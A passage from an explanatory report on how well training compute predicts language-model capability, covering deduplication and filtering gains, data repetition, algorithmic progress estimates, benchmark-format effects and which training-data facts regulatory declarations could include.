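The reported gains come from fitted curves that extend far beyond the training runs. The plot covers budgets from 10^21 to 10^35 FLOP, and nearly all of that range is extrapolated. The gains are also inconsistent. The stricter method reportedly needs a tenth of the compute of exact deduplication, which reportedly needs a hundredth of the compute of no deduplication. Together, these imply a gain of 1,000 times, but the paper gives 300. All three figures could be right only if they describe different points on curves that are not parallel.

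Another problem is that the dataset's fitted floor fell from 0.50 to 0.05 once exact copies were removed. A floor that close to zero would mean that a large enough model could predict human writing almost perfectly. The team treats any floor below 0.1 as a failed fit, and found such floors in 59% of its 299 combinations of training and test text. Even when the training and test text were similar, the floor could be identified only if the fit included models with at least 2 billion parameters and runs of at least 5 billion tokens. A more stable method, which pulls the floor towards a plausible value, cut the failures to 3.3%, but the gains of 100 and 300 times come from the original fits.

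The printed constants also imply implausible losses within the range of the experiments. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens without deduplication, they give a loss of about 9, while the 2022 formula gives 2.58 for a run of that size on DeepMind's corpus. The test text and the tokens differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Forecasters should therefore treat the gains of 100 and 300 times as products of the curve fitting and not use them.

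### Why duplicates may hurt large models more

The smaller claim that the benefit of deduplication grows with scale has better support. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million different documents, so some documents were repeated. The smallest models followed the normal scaling curve even with a small pool, but the larger ones did increasingly worse than the curve predicted, so a developer who tested only small models would have concluded that the repetition was harmless.

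Large models may also treat some documents as duplicates when small models do not. The evidence comes from comparing the changes that two documents would make to a model's parameters during training. In weak models, an English page and its German translation produced quite different changes, because the models responded mainly to the specific words. In more capable models, the changes were much more alike, so a model that has trained on the English page learns less from the translation.

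The team expresses this as an effective number of documents:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents the model reads, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ measures how similarly the model responds to two versions of the same meaning, from 0 to 1. Suppose a corpus has 2 billion documents but only 1 billion distinct meanings. That corpus is worth about 1.7 billion documents to a weak model with a ρ of 0.1, but only 1 billion to a stronger model with a ρ of 0.5.

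Larger corpora also contain more near-repetition. In FineWeb-Edu, the similarity in meaning between each document and its nearest neighbour rose steadily with sample size up to about a million documents, and much faster beyond 10 million. In a corpus written entirely by a model, the acceleration began at about a tenth of that size, which suggests that synthetic text runs out of new content sooner.

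The link to training results remains partly theoretical. Kazdan and colleagues lacked the resources to train models large enough to treat translations as duplicates, so their training experiments used exact copies, which they describe as a worst case.

### When unfiltered text wins

A large run also soon uses up the text that passes a strict filter, and then has to repeat it. At some point, the model would learn more from the pages the filter removed than from seeing the same text again.

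Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, looked for that point. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool. Unlike the "unfiltered" text in most other studies, it had not been through a language check, rules or deduplication. They then made five filtered versions:

| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "and" | 50.4% |
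| No excessive repetition within a document | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| All the rules used for RefinedWeb | 13% |
| The full DCLM-Baseline pipeline | 2.1% |

They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on the unfiltered text and on each of the five filtered versions until the loss stopped improving or they reached their compute limit. They then measured the loss on three collections of English text. With little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results, and the smallest model never did better with it than with the looser filters. But for models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions, even though most of it was not in English. This happened sooner for larger models.

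The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which is very few for a model with a billion parameters. The team therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, and the unfiltered sample still did better.

Large models could tolerate much worse text than ordinary web pages. Mohri and colleagues added documents made of random strings, and others whose words they had shuffled. This harmed the smallest model, but the harm shrank as models grew. With enough training, a model with 330 million parameters did better when they added up to four times as much shuffled text as there was ordinary text. A model can still learn from shuffled text which words occur together, such as "yeast" and "dough" in a bread recipe. The researchers suggest that a large model has room to learn the patterns of bad text separately, while in a small model those patterns crowd out the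 useful ones.

False statements would be more harmful than noise, since a model that often reads the wrong capital of France will learn the wrong capital. The team checked a sample of web pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects. In each subject, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one. This brief check doesn't rule out subjects in which errors are common.

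### How far away is the crossover?

To project the result to the whole web, the team repeated the comparison with larger samples and models, up to 10 billion tokens and 7 billion parameters. This time they compared the unfiltered text with only the RefinedWeb version. With a billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text took the lead after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three through the 2-billion-token sample and ten through the 10-billion-token sample. The crossover comes later with larger samples and earlier with larger models.

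They combined the two trends twice, first assuming that a developer trains on 600 tokens per parameter, the ratio they attribute to DeepSeek V4, and then assuming that the model reads the whole pool four times. Both calculations put the crossover for the full pool of 240 trillion tokens near 10^30 FLOP.

The paper estimates that the largest current training runs use about 5×10^26 FLOP. The crossover, at about 10^30 FLOP, is some 2,000 times that amount and ten times the 10^29 FLOP projected by 2030 in one forecast. At 600 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^30 FLOP would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters and make about 42 passes over the pool. With the same compute but only four passes, the model would have about 170 trillion parameters. The agreement between the two projections offers only limited reassurance, because they describe very different runs and both extrapolate the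 same measurements from a pool of 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times larger.

The result suggests that the gain from a fixed filter will shrink as training runs grow, which agrees with Apple's finding that larger runs favour looser filters. The gain should shrink much earlier where the pool of data is small, as it is for many languages and specialist subjects. For now, the result does not suggest that developers should stop filtering the web.

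Experiments in German show that filtered text can keep its advantage through several repetitions. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) compared 3.6 passes through the best 28 billion tokens of a German web corpus with a single pass through 100 billion tokens chosen at random from the same corpus. Training on the filtered text raised the average score over six benchmarks by 4.89 points for a model with 350 million parameters and by 5.14 points for one with a billion. The smaller model still scored higher with filtered text after seven passes.

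These results are compatible with the crossover, because seven passes is a modest amount of repetition and even the random text came from a corpus that had already been deduplicated and lightly filtered. The slight growth in the lead is weak evidence of a trend, since it is based on two model sizes. Aynetdinov and colleagues say it is unclear whether the advantage would hold at the scale of commercial models.

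### Mixture-of-experts models run out of text sooner

Mohri and colleagues tested only dense models, but many of the largest models are now mixtures of experts. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found that repeated text harms mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones. They compared the two types at equal numbers of active parameters, from 80 million to 1 billion. At each size, they fixed the total number of training tokens and varied how much of the text was new.

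With new text, the mixture-of-experts models performed better than the dense models, which is why developers use them. But among models with 80 million active parameters, training on the same text four times began to harm the mixture-of-experts models, while the dense models could be trained on it eight times with little harm. At 32 repetitions, the dense models performed better. The harm depended on the total number of parameters, including those inactive for a given token. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so two runs with the same declared compute can differ in how many times they can reuse a corpus before repetition harms the model.

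The cause seems to be that each expert, or part of the network, sees much the same small share of the text on every pass and becomes too specialised in it. This happens because the router, the component that decides which experts process each token, settles its decisions early in training. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the damage considerably. With strong versions of such methods, mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones even after 64 repetitions, but no method fully made up for the lack of new text.

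Jha and colleagues also compared one pass through unfiltered web text with 32 passes through text selected by the DCLM-Baseline filter. The unfiltered text gave better results, although they expect that a moderate filter with moderate repetition would beat both. Mixing in fresh text from another source sometimes reduced the harm from repetition. New web pages did so for repeated academic papers, but not for repeated code.

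When a developer is short of good text, the gain from strict filtering would therefore probably fade sooner in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense one, unless the developer also changes the training method. The largest model in these experiments had 8.5 billion total parameters, so the exact number of tolerable repetitions may differ in much larger models.

### Carrying a multiplier up to a frontier run

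Apple fitted the curves behind its 4.7-fold gain to runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOP. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP is about 83,000 times larger. If the formula for M applies and the baseline corpus has an exponent of 0.050, the multiplier at that scale would depend on the better corpus's exponent as follows.

| Exponent for the better corpus (illustration) | Multiplier at 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 0.045 | 1.5 |
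| 0.048 | 3.0 |
| 0.050 | 4.7 |
| 0.052 | 7.4 |
| 0.055 | 15 |

Apple's runs covered a thousandfold range of compute. Over that range, an exponent of 0.045 instead of 0.050 would change the ratio of the losses by 3.5%, which careful experiments could detect. An exponent of 0.048 would change it by only 1.4%, which they could easily miss. So even after a good set of small runs, a developer might not know whether a gain of 4.7 will become 3 or 7 at the frontier.

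That range assumes that the curves stay straight, but they will bend if the large run uses up text that the small runs barely touched. A developer can reduce this error by making the small runs repeat scarce text as often as the large one will, and can check the curve by predicting the result of a medium-sized run before training it. Outsiders usually have only the published multiplier. They can't tell how large a run it will hold for unless they also know the range of compute over which the developer measured it and how many times each run repeated its text.

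Developers also change their data as their runs grow. They can loosen a filter, remove more duplicates or add rewritten text when the old approach stops working. A company that keeps doing this may have an advantage that lasts much longer than that of any one dataset. Even if the gain from a particular filter fades, the company's models won't necessarily fall back to the baseline curve.

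## How wrong is a forecast that uses compute alone?

A forecast based on training compute alone goes wrong when its curve is out of date or when a model's data and training methods are unusually good or bad for their time. Developers keep improving both, so a curve fitted to 2023 models underestimates the capability of a model trained in 2026. Models of the same age and compute also differ widely in capability. Either source of error can put the predicted score on a hard exam off by 20 percentage points or more. In a test on 92 open models, adding coarse facts about data and architecture to a forecast based on the size of the training run reduced its error by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark.

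Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, put both errors into one equation. They fitted it to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + 0.79 log₁₀C + period + developer + model

Here p is the score as a fraction, C is the training compute and a is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the left-hand side, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. The period term covers progress that all developers share, the developer term covers what one company does better than others, and the model term covers everything else. A regulator who knows only a model's training compute doesn't know the values of these last three terms.

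### How quickly does a curve go out of date?

According to Mertens and colleagues, developers using the methods of late 2022 and 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match the scores of late 2024 and early 2025. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of roughly 3.4 a year.

A better-known estimate covers a longer period. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected the losses of about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. They took the 2022 loss formula and replaced the numbers of parameters and tokens with effective numbers that grow over time:

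N_eff = N e^(gY) and D_eff = D e^(hY)

Y is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are rates fitted to the data. A later model therefore counts as having more parameters and more training text. The fitted rates imply that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that pace, a training run performs as well as one from three years earlier that used about 20 times as much compute.

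The formula assumes that all developers improve at the same steady rate and that small and large runs gain equally. In a review of such estimates, Epoch AI cites a criticism that the first assumption alone could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

The review lists other estimates with central values from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. Some researchers pick a level of capability and track the least compute needed to reach it over time, but only a handful of models are at any one level. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a year, that difference would be a gain of more than 200-million-fold.

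Other researchers fit a statistical model, so their answer depends on its assumptions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how much extra compute helps within one family of Meta's Llama models, then attributes the rest of the improvement across the industry to better recipes. The estimated gain from recipes is 5-fold a year using the first Llama family, 4-fold using Llama 2 and 20-fold using Llama 3.1.

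The review's author guesses that the gain is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. This guess includes training after the main run, which most of the other estimates capture poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2-fold to 6-fold, citing a 2024 study.

Suppose a three-year-old curve predicts a score of 50% on MMLU-Pro. We can use the slope of 0.79 from the equation above to convert each yearly rate into the score a forecaster should have expected.

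| Assumed yearly gain | Gain over three years | Score to expect instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 8-fold | 67% |
| 2.7-fold (Ho and colleagues) | about 20-fold | 73% |
| 3.4-fold (Mertens and colleagues) | about 40-fold | 78% |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1,000-fold | 91% |
| 50-fold (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 125,000-fold | 98% |

The conversion is only an illustration, because the rates come from different tests. But the rows differ too much for a forecaster to correct an old curve with a standard yearly adjustment. Fitting a new curve to recent models would work better, although developers often don't publish the training compute figures this requires.

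### How much of the ageing comes from data?

A curve may already include much of the progress that Ho and colleagues measured. Their rate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by training small models with and without particular improvements. Most of the improvements raised training efficiency by a factor of less than two, and all of them together raised it by a factor of less than ten.

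Two changes became more valuable as training runs grew. One was the move from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The other was the 2022 correction to earlier advice on how to split compute between parameters and tokens. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both gains to 2023 compute levels and estimated 352-fold for the transformer and 3.7-fold for the new split. Together with smaller improvements, these account for 3,360-fold of the 22,000-fold total. They extrapolated a long way, since their largest models had 29 million parameters.

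*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, explains why yearly rates of algorithmic progress are misleading when an algorithm's advantage grows with compute. If a developer switched to transformers in 2018 and afterwards only added compute, the method of Ho and colleagues would still record algorithmic progress every year, because the transformer's lead over the LSTM widens as training runs grow. A curve fitted to transformers in 2022 already reflects the transformer's slope and the corrected split of compute between model size and data, so it needs no adjustment for either.

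Better data can still make such a curve out of date, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test for this. They cite earlier work that suggests a gain of at most threefold from data, but they consider that estimate highly uncertain and leave it out of their total. They also measured progress by loss, which can miss improvements that show up mainly on benchmark questions.

An experiment published in September 2026 directly compared data and model recipes. The researchers picked one public recipe and one public corpus to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an earlier model in Ai2's open family. The corpora ran from OpenWebText, a small collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web corpus. The researchers trained models with different combinations of recipe and corpus, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on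 ten fairly easy benchmarks.

Moving from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus had a compute multiplier of 12.0, and moving from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one had a multiplier of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement had mostly independent effects on scores. Adding one number for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variation in scores, although this part of the experiment had only one run per combination. However, changing both at once gave a compute gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold product of the two multipliers.

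The researchers doubt that data would matter as much in larger models, which need more text and can tolerate messier text. Many improvements to model recipes also do little for a small run but keep a very large one from breaking down. The largest current runs use about 50 million times as much compute as the largest in this experiment. But the team did not test synthetic data, and its benchmarks tested coding and harder problem-solving poorly. Both limitations could make data's contribution look too small.

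Nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about a six-hundredth of the cost. A February 2026 post attributes a factor of eight in this saving to better data, a factor of five to better learning algorithms and the rest to hardware and software optimisation. These factors are guesses, but the one for data is close to the measured 12.0.

Epoch AI's reviewer thinks that data quality and changes that help more in larger training runs are both important. The reviewer also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent changes do.

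### Training for the test's format

Some of the apparent ageing comes from the format of benchmark questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models, which have not yet been separately trained to follow instructions. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than earlier ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

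The team then gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before testing it on MMLU and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The newer models' lead disappeared on both. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, which suggests that the newer ones had already seen plenty of similar material. Some developers had by then begun to add instructions and answers to their main training data, or to choose their data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores.

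Newer models' lead on MMLU came mostly from skill at answering multiple-choice questions. Even without extra training, the lead disappeared when the team stopped listing the options and instead checked which answer each model gave the highest probability. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear lead until the team rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches a model both mathematics and the test's format. It shows that older models could catch up with suitable training, but the newer models' ability is still real. In both cases, the problem for a forecaster is that a small amount of the right data, which takes almost no compute to train on, can shift a score as much as a large increase in the size of the training run.

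Equal preparation also made compute a much better predictor of MMLU scores. Among the older models, a curve based on compute explained 63% of the variation before the models were trained on 64,000 example questions and 95% afterwards. Compute therefore seems to be a better guide to what a model could score after suitable training than to what it scores on release. A regulator would need access to the models, not just a declaration, to prepare them all in the same way.

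*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* reaches a similar conclusion from thousands of post-trained models. For each level of compute, it estimates a ceiling, the score that 98% of models should not exceed. When the ceiling was fitted to one period's models, the share of the next period's models below it was within two percentage points of 98% on four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. At 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling on MMLU-Pro is a score of 56%.

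The ceiling on hard mathematics problems kept rising, so an old one would have been too low for the subject in which developers were improving fastest. The test also covered only one period ahead, usually three months, and ended in March 2025, so it doesn't show that any of the ceilings would last for several years. A ceiling that does hold is useful to a regulator who wants to know the most that a run of a given size could produce, but it is little help in estimating how far below the ceiling a particular model lies.

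### Models of the same age

Across the 809 models that Mertens and colleagues studied, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Even among models from the same company, large differences remained after adjusting for release date and compute. A model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th percentile. With a slope of 0.79, that gap is the difference between scoring 65% and 35%. On the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH, the efficiency gap was 186-fold.

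The estimated compute multiplier also varies by company. Relative to small developers, it was 2.3 for DeepSeek and 60.5 for Microsoft. Microsoft's figure is probably high partly because its Phi models were trained on synthetic textbooks, and the 6ND estimate leaves out the generating model's compute. But the equation can't separate the effect of data from the effects of fine-tuning, teacher models or good engineering.

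Compute explains much more about the very best models, where it accounts for 80–90% of performance. The compute behind the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, which outweighed most differences in recipe. Compute can therefore be used to distinguish a frontier model from a small one, but it is a poor way to rank two models of similar size. It is least reliable for small, efficient models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, so a newer model can fall below a compute threshold for reporting that an equally capable older model exceeded.

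In September 2026, the company Magic reported that its training recipe was more than ten times as compute-efficient as those of the leading open-weight base models, whose parameters anyone can download. It estimated that its recipe was 48 times as compute-efficient as DeepSeek V4 Pro's on private code, 45 times on research papers and 127 times on worked mathematics problems. Compared with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the estimates were 47 times on code but only 15 times on mathematics. On these figures, a regulator who used DeepSeek's curve to judge Magic's model would underestimate its effective compute by a factor of 45 to 127, depending on the subject.

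These are the company's own figures, and they do not isolate the effect of data. Magic attributes the gain to tens of changes in architecture, optimiser, training objective and data curation. Some of the gap may also come from over-training, since Mohri and colleagues put DeepSeek V4 at 600 tokens per parameter, far above the ratio that reaches a given loss with the least compute.

NVIDIA's comparison of 8-billion-parameter models, mentioned earlier, shows the effect of data alone. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that the average score on ten tasks was 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu, 57.0 with DCLM's data and 60.1 with the best part of Nemotron-CC. All three are carefully filtered public corpora from 2024, so scores can differ by about 7 points even among developers who all choose their data carefully.

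Forecasts work better within a single model family, whose members share most of their recipe. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 base models from 21 families. They found that three underlying measures captured about 97% of the variation across a range of benchmarks, and that the first, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80%. Within each family, these measures rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

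S = θ_f log C + ν_f

S is the measure of ability, and θ_f and ν_f are the slope and starting level for family f. For general ability, the line explained more than 90% of the variation within a family. A regulator could therefore make a reasonable forecast for a new, larger member of a family whose smaller members have published scores, but for a developer's first model, both the slope and the starting level are unknown.

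Ruan and colleagues could also predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent on multi-step tasks from its scores on simpler tests, using the relationship between those scores and agent performance in weaker models. This method doesn't need a compute figure, but it does need test results for the model itself.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that preparation for the test may be the main reason why model families differ in efficiency. Before the extra training, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked far more efficient than Llama 2 or Pythia, an older family trained on the Pile. Afterwards, all three followed much the same curve. They suspect that test preparation also benefits corpora with a reputation for quality, such as DCLM, whose filter favours text resembling a popular set of instructions and answers.

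Another part of the difference arises in the step from general loss to performance on a task. Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe that step with the formula

L_task = K(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

L_text is the loss on general text, and L_task is the loss on the correct answers to test questions. Each E is the lowest achievable loss for a given training corpus, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. The curve depends mainly on the corpus. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network, hardly changed it, and neither did changing the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens.

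Two models trained on the same corpus to the same loss should do about equally well on a task, even if their architectures differ. Architecture still affects how much compute a model needs to reach that loss. Data affect both the compute needed and how well a model with a given loss does on the task, so a regulator forecasting capability learns less from a model's architecture than from its corpus.

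### How much do coarse facts help?

Liu and colleagues tested whether a few published facts about a model improve a forecast of its scores. They collected 92 open base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. For each, they recorded details of the architecture and how much of the training data came from each of five domains: web, code, books, reference works and academic text. Many developers had not published the full breakdown, so the team also used features of text the models generated.

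They made the forecasts with XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. Each tree sorts models by features such as whether they were trained on more than a certain number of tokens, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. They fitted the program to two-thirds of the models, predicted the scores of the remaining third, and rotated the groups until every model had a predicted score. They did this once with only the numbers of parameters and tokens, and once with the extra facts added. The table gives the average error in percentage points for each, and the error from guessing the median score every time.

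| Benchmark | Median guess | Parameters and tokens | With extra facts | Error removed by extra facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (with five worked examples) | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 | 11% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 12.26 | 3.93 | 3.18 | 19% |
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |
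| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 10.14 | 3.39 | 3.09 | 9% |

The extra facts improved the forecast on every benchmark, and the improvement was statistically significant, but most of the error remained. On MMLU, knowing the size of the run removed two-thirds of the error, and adding the extra facts reduced it by less than half a point more. Coding is the ability that compute predicts worst in this group. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, knowing the size of the run removed less than a third of the error, and even with the extra facts, which are coarse, the average error was still almost 7 points.

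On some benchmarks, the choice of forecasting method mattered more than the extra facts. A simple curve based on the logarithms of parameters and tokens missed MMLU scores by 8.39 points, while XGBoost missed by 3.97 using the same two inputs. Even the simpler forecasts used parameters and tokens separately, and a compute figure alone does not provide those two values.

The gain from declared data shares alone must be smaller than the last column suggests, because the extra facts include architecture and generated text. The team also chose which facts to keep by how much they reduced the error on these same models, which probably makes the result look better than it is. Many of the models are also closely related to others in the set. A forecast for one Pythia model is easier if the program was trained on results from another, and a regulator would not have that help when forecasting a new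 developer's model.

The method also can't extrapolate beyond its data. A decision tree gives a run larger than any in its data the same forecast as a similar run at the top of the range, so its forecasts stop rising with scale. Most of the models that Liu and colleagues used were trained on 50 billion to 3 trillion tokens, while Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion. The set has no mixture-of-experts models, no models with further training after pretraining and nothing from 2025 or 2026. The error rates therefore apply to predictions within the range of these older open models, and errors at today's frontier are probably larger.

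The share of code in the training data was among the most useful facts for forecasting performance. Models with more than 20–25% code tended to do better on HumanEval and worse on language tests, and the earlier estimate of 15–25% is based on this pattern. Because the 92 models differ in many other ways, the team checked this by training 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures of one public corpus, for 10 billion tokens each. The results largely agreed with the estimate, and about 8% code was best for language alone.

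A second check gave a less clear result. Among the 92 models, those with more web text tended to score lower on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In the new runs, accuracy fell with more web text, as expected, but a measure based on loss was slightly better at 50% web text than at 30%.

A forecaster who knows the shares of five domains in the training data can account for only part of its effect, because much of that effect arises within a domain. In Apple's experiments, filtering web text had the same effect on average as multiplying compute by 4.7, yet the text counted as web text before and after. NVIDIA compared FineWeb-Edu, DCLM's data and Nemotron-CC, which are all text from the web, and a forecaster who knew only that could not predict the 7-point spread between them.

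## Which coarse facts about training data could a declaration include?

A developer could report summary facts about its training data without releasing the data. It could give the shares of web text, code and other domains, but these would not distinguish a carefully filtered web corpus from a mediocre one. The best remedy is probably a standard experiment in which someone trains the same small model on a sample of the developer's data and on several public corpora, then compares the results. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) found that comparing models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora was better for a model nearly eight times their size about 80% of the time.

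The forms that developers already complete for the European Union and California do not require such an experiment, and they omit most of the other facts a forecaster would want. They were designed to address copyright and transparency, not to predict capability.

Every candidate below assumes that the declaration also gives the number of parameters and the number of training tokens.

### Shares by domain and language

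The share of code in the training data is the coarse fact with the best evidence for including it. A forecaster can use it to predict coding ability separately from ability with prose, and it was among the most useful facts in Liu and colleagues' study of 92 open models. A declaration could use that study's five domains, which match the level of detail developers usually give about their data, and add mathematics as a sixth.

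The evidence for language shares is weaker. The same study recorded the share of English text, but most of its models are English, so it cannot show how a large share of other languages affects a forecast. A forecaster using a curve built on English corpora would probably overestimate the English test scores of a model with half its training tokens in other languages.

Producing these shares takes almost no work. The software that feeds text to a model already needs a sampling weight for each source, so the developer only has to add up the weights. Few developers publish the result, however. Islam and Zaman (*What Carries Forward?*, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 base-model releases against 24 criteria from a transparency index. Developers had documented the size of the training data well enough for 37 releases, but the shares of domains for only three and the shares of languages for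 only two. Meta gave the proportion of each named source for its first Llama model, but no equivalent breakdown for later ones. The main drawback of publishing a finer breakdown is that it gives competitors more of what the developer learned from its mixture experiments.

Broad domains can also obscure the material that matters most to a regulator. If a declaration said only that 5% of the data was academic papers, a regulator couldn't tell whether that included a few billion tokens on virology. A declaration meant for safety would need a separate line for specialist collections on dangerous subjects, and another for subjects that the developer filtered out.

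### Synthetic text and its generator

A forecaster needs to know what share of a model's training text was synthetic, what kind it was and which model generated it. The share alone is not enough to tell whether the synthetic text helped, because rewritten pages and textbook chapters had very different effects in Meta's experiments. Knowing which model generated the text helps a forecaster judge whether the new model might have gained skills it could not have learned from the source pages.

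The benefit also depends on the rest of the run. Qin and colleagues divide training into three regimes, according to whether compute, data or model size most limits the result. They find that repeated and paraphrased text adds less when fresh text is plentiful or the model is larger. The declaration should therefore give the number of fresh tokens as well as the synthetic share.

A developer that ran the model that generated the text has all of this in its logs. A developer that bought or downloaded the text may know only what the supplier disclosed. Nobody can count the chatbot-written pages in an ordinary web crawl, so a workable rule would cover only text that the developer knows a model wrote or rewrote.

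### How much text the developer kept, and how often the model read it

The fraction of the raw pool that survives deduplication and filtering shows how strict the developer was. It reveals little about quality, since deleting 98% of the pool at random would give the same figure as DCLM's full pipeline. Experiments by Mohri and colleagues also showed that the value of strictness depends on compute. The fraction is more useful if the developer also reports how many distinct tokens remained and how many times the model was trained on them.

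*InfoLaw*, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance (2026), shows how much a forecaster can do with such counts. They scored 3.7 trillion tokens of deduplicated web text for quality and sorted them into six bands, from the best 5% to the worst 20%. They trained models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters on mixtures that favoured the best bands to different degrees. In one comparison, one model was trained on the best band about 16 times and another about 10 times. The two did equally well early in training, but the model with more repetition finished with a higher loss.

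The team's formula adds up the information that a model takes from each band:

I = Σ f_d M_d log(K) (1 − e^(−λR_d/log(K)))

For band d, M_d is the number of distinct tokens, R_d is the number of times the model reads them and f_d is the amount of information per token, which is higher for better bands. K is the total number of training tokens, and λ sets how quickly repetition uses up a text's value for a model of a given size. Loss then falls as a power of I:

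L = 3.74 × I^(−0.044)

The team fitted this to 27 small runs and used it to predict the loss of larger ones, some with new mixtures, at up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens. The predictions were off by 0.15% on average and 0.96% at worst. An ordinary curve based on compute alone was too optimistic because it did not account for the repetition.

All of this text came from one corpus, and the team scored it with one method, so the fitted values would not carry over to another company's bands. A regulator could publish a scoring program for every developer to run on a sample of its data. Scoring would take little compute because quality classifiers are small, and developers could get the other counts directly from their logs.

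### The mixture of the last phase

A declaration should give the shares separately for each phase of training, with the number of tokens in each, because a short final phase such as OLMo 3's midtraining barely changes the overall shares. Developers also change the mixture during training. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a project that revised the proportions of web pages, code, mathematics, books and papers and added new question-and-answer data. The developers did this partly in response to tests of how much the unfinished model could still gain from post-training.

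No study has yet measured how much knowing the last mixture improves a forecast. The reason to include it is that developers put a lot of effort into choosing it. Including it adds one line per phase to the declaration, but the developer can't fill that line in until the run is over.

### Compute for curating and generating data

The compute used to generate synthetic training data is a poor guide to capability, as Meta's tests of larger generators showed. Declaring it would mainly reveal computation that a developer has moved out of the training run. The developer can estimate this figure from its own logs, unless the generator is another company's closed model.

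### The closest public corpus

A declaration could name the public corpus that most resembles the training data. This takes one line and lets a forecaster use measurements that others have made. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the September 2026 experiment described earlier, found that moving to each year's newer public corpus was worth as much, on average, as multiplying compute by 1.51.

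The name of a corpus is more useful in a declaration than its date. In that experiment, models trained on the Pile did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because patents, court opinions and computer code help little with multiple-choice questions about everyday English. The measured difference between corpora also depends on the tests. Gohari (2026), in *GneissWeb*, reports that models trained on a new web corpus beat models trained on FineWeb by 2.73 points on 11 benchmarks, but by only 1.75 points on a wider set of 20.

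A developer might misjudge which corpus is closest to its training data, or name a weaker one to make its model look less capable. A small training run can test the comparison directly.

### The reference test

The test would have three steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of about 15 billion tokens from its training data.
2. Someone trains a standard model with 150 million parameters on the sample, using a fixed recipe.
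3. They score it on common texts and rank it against copies of the same model trained on public corpora.

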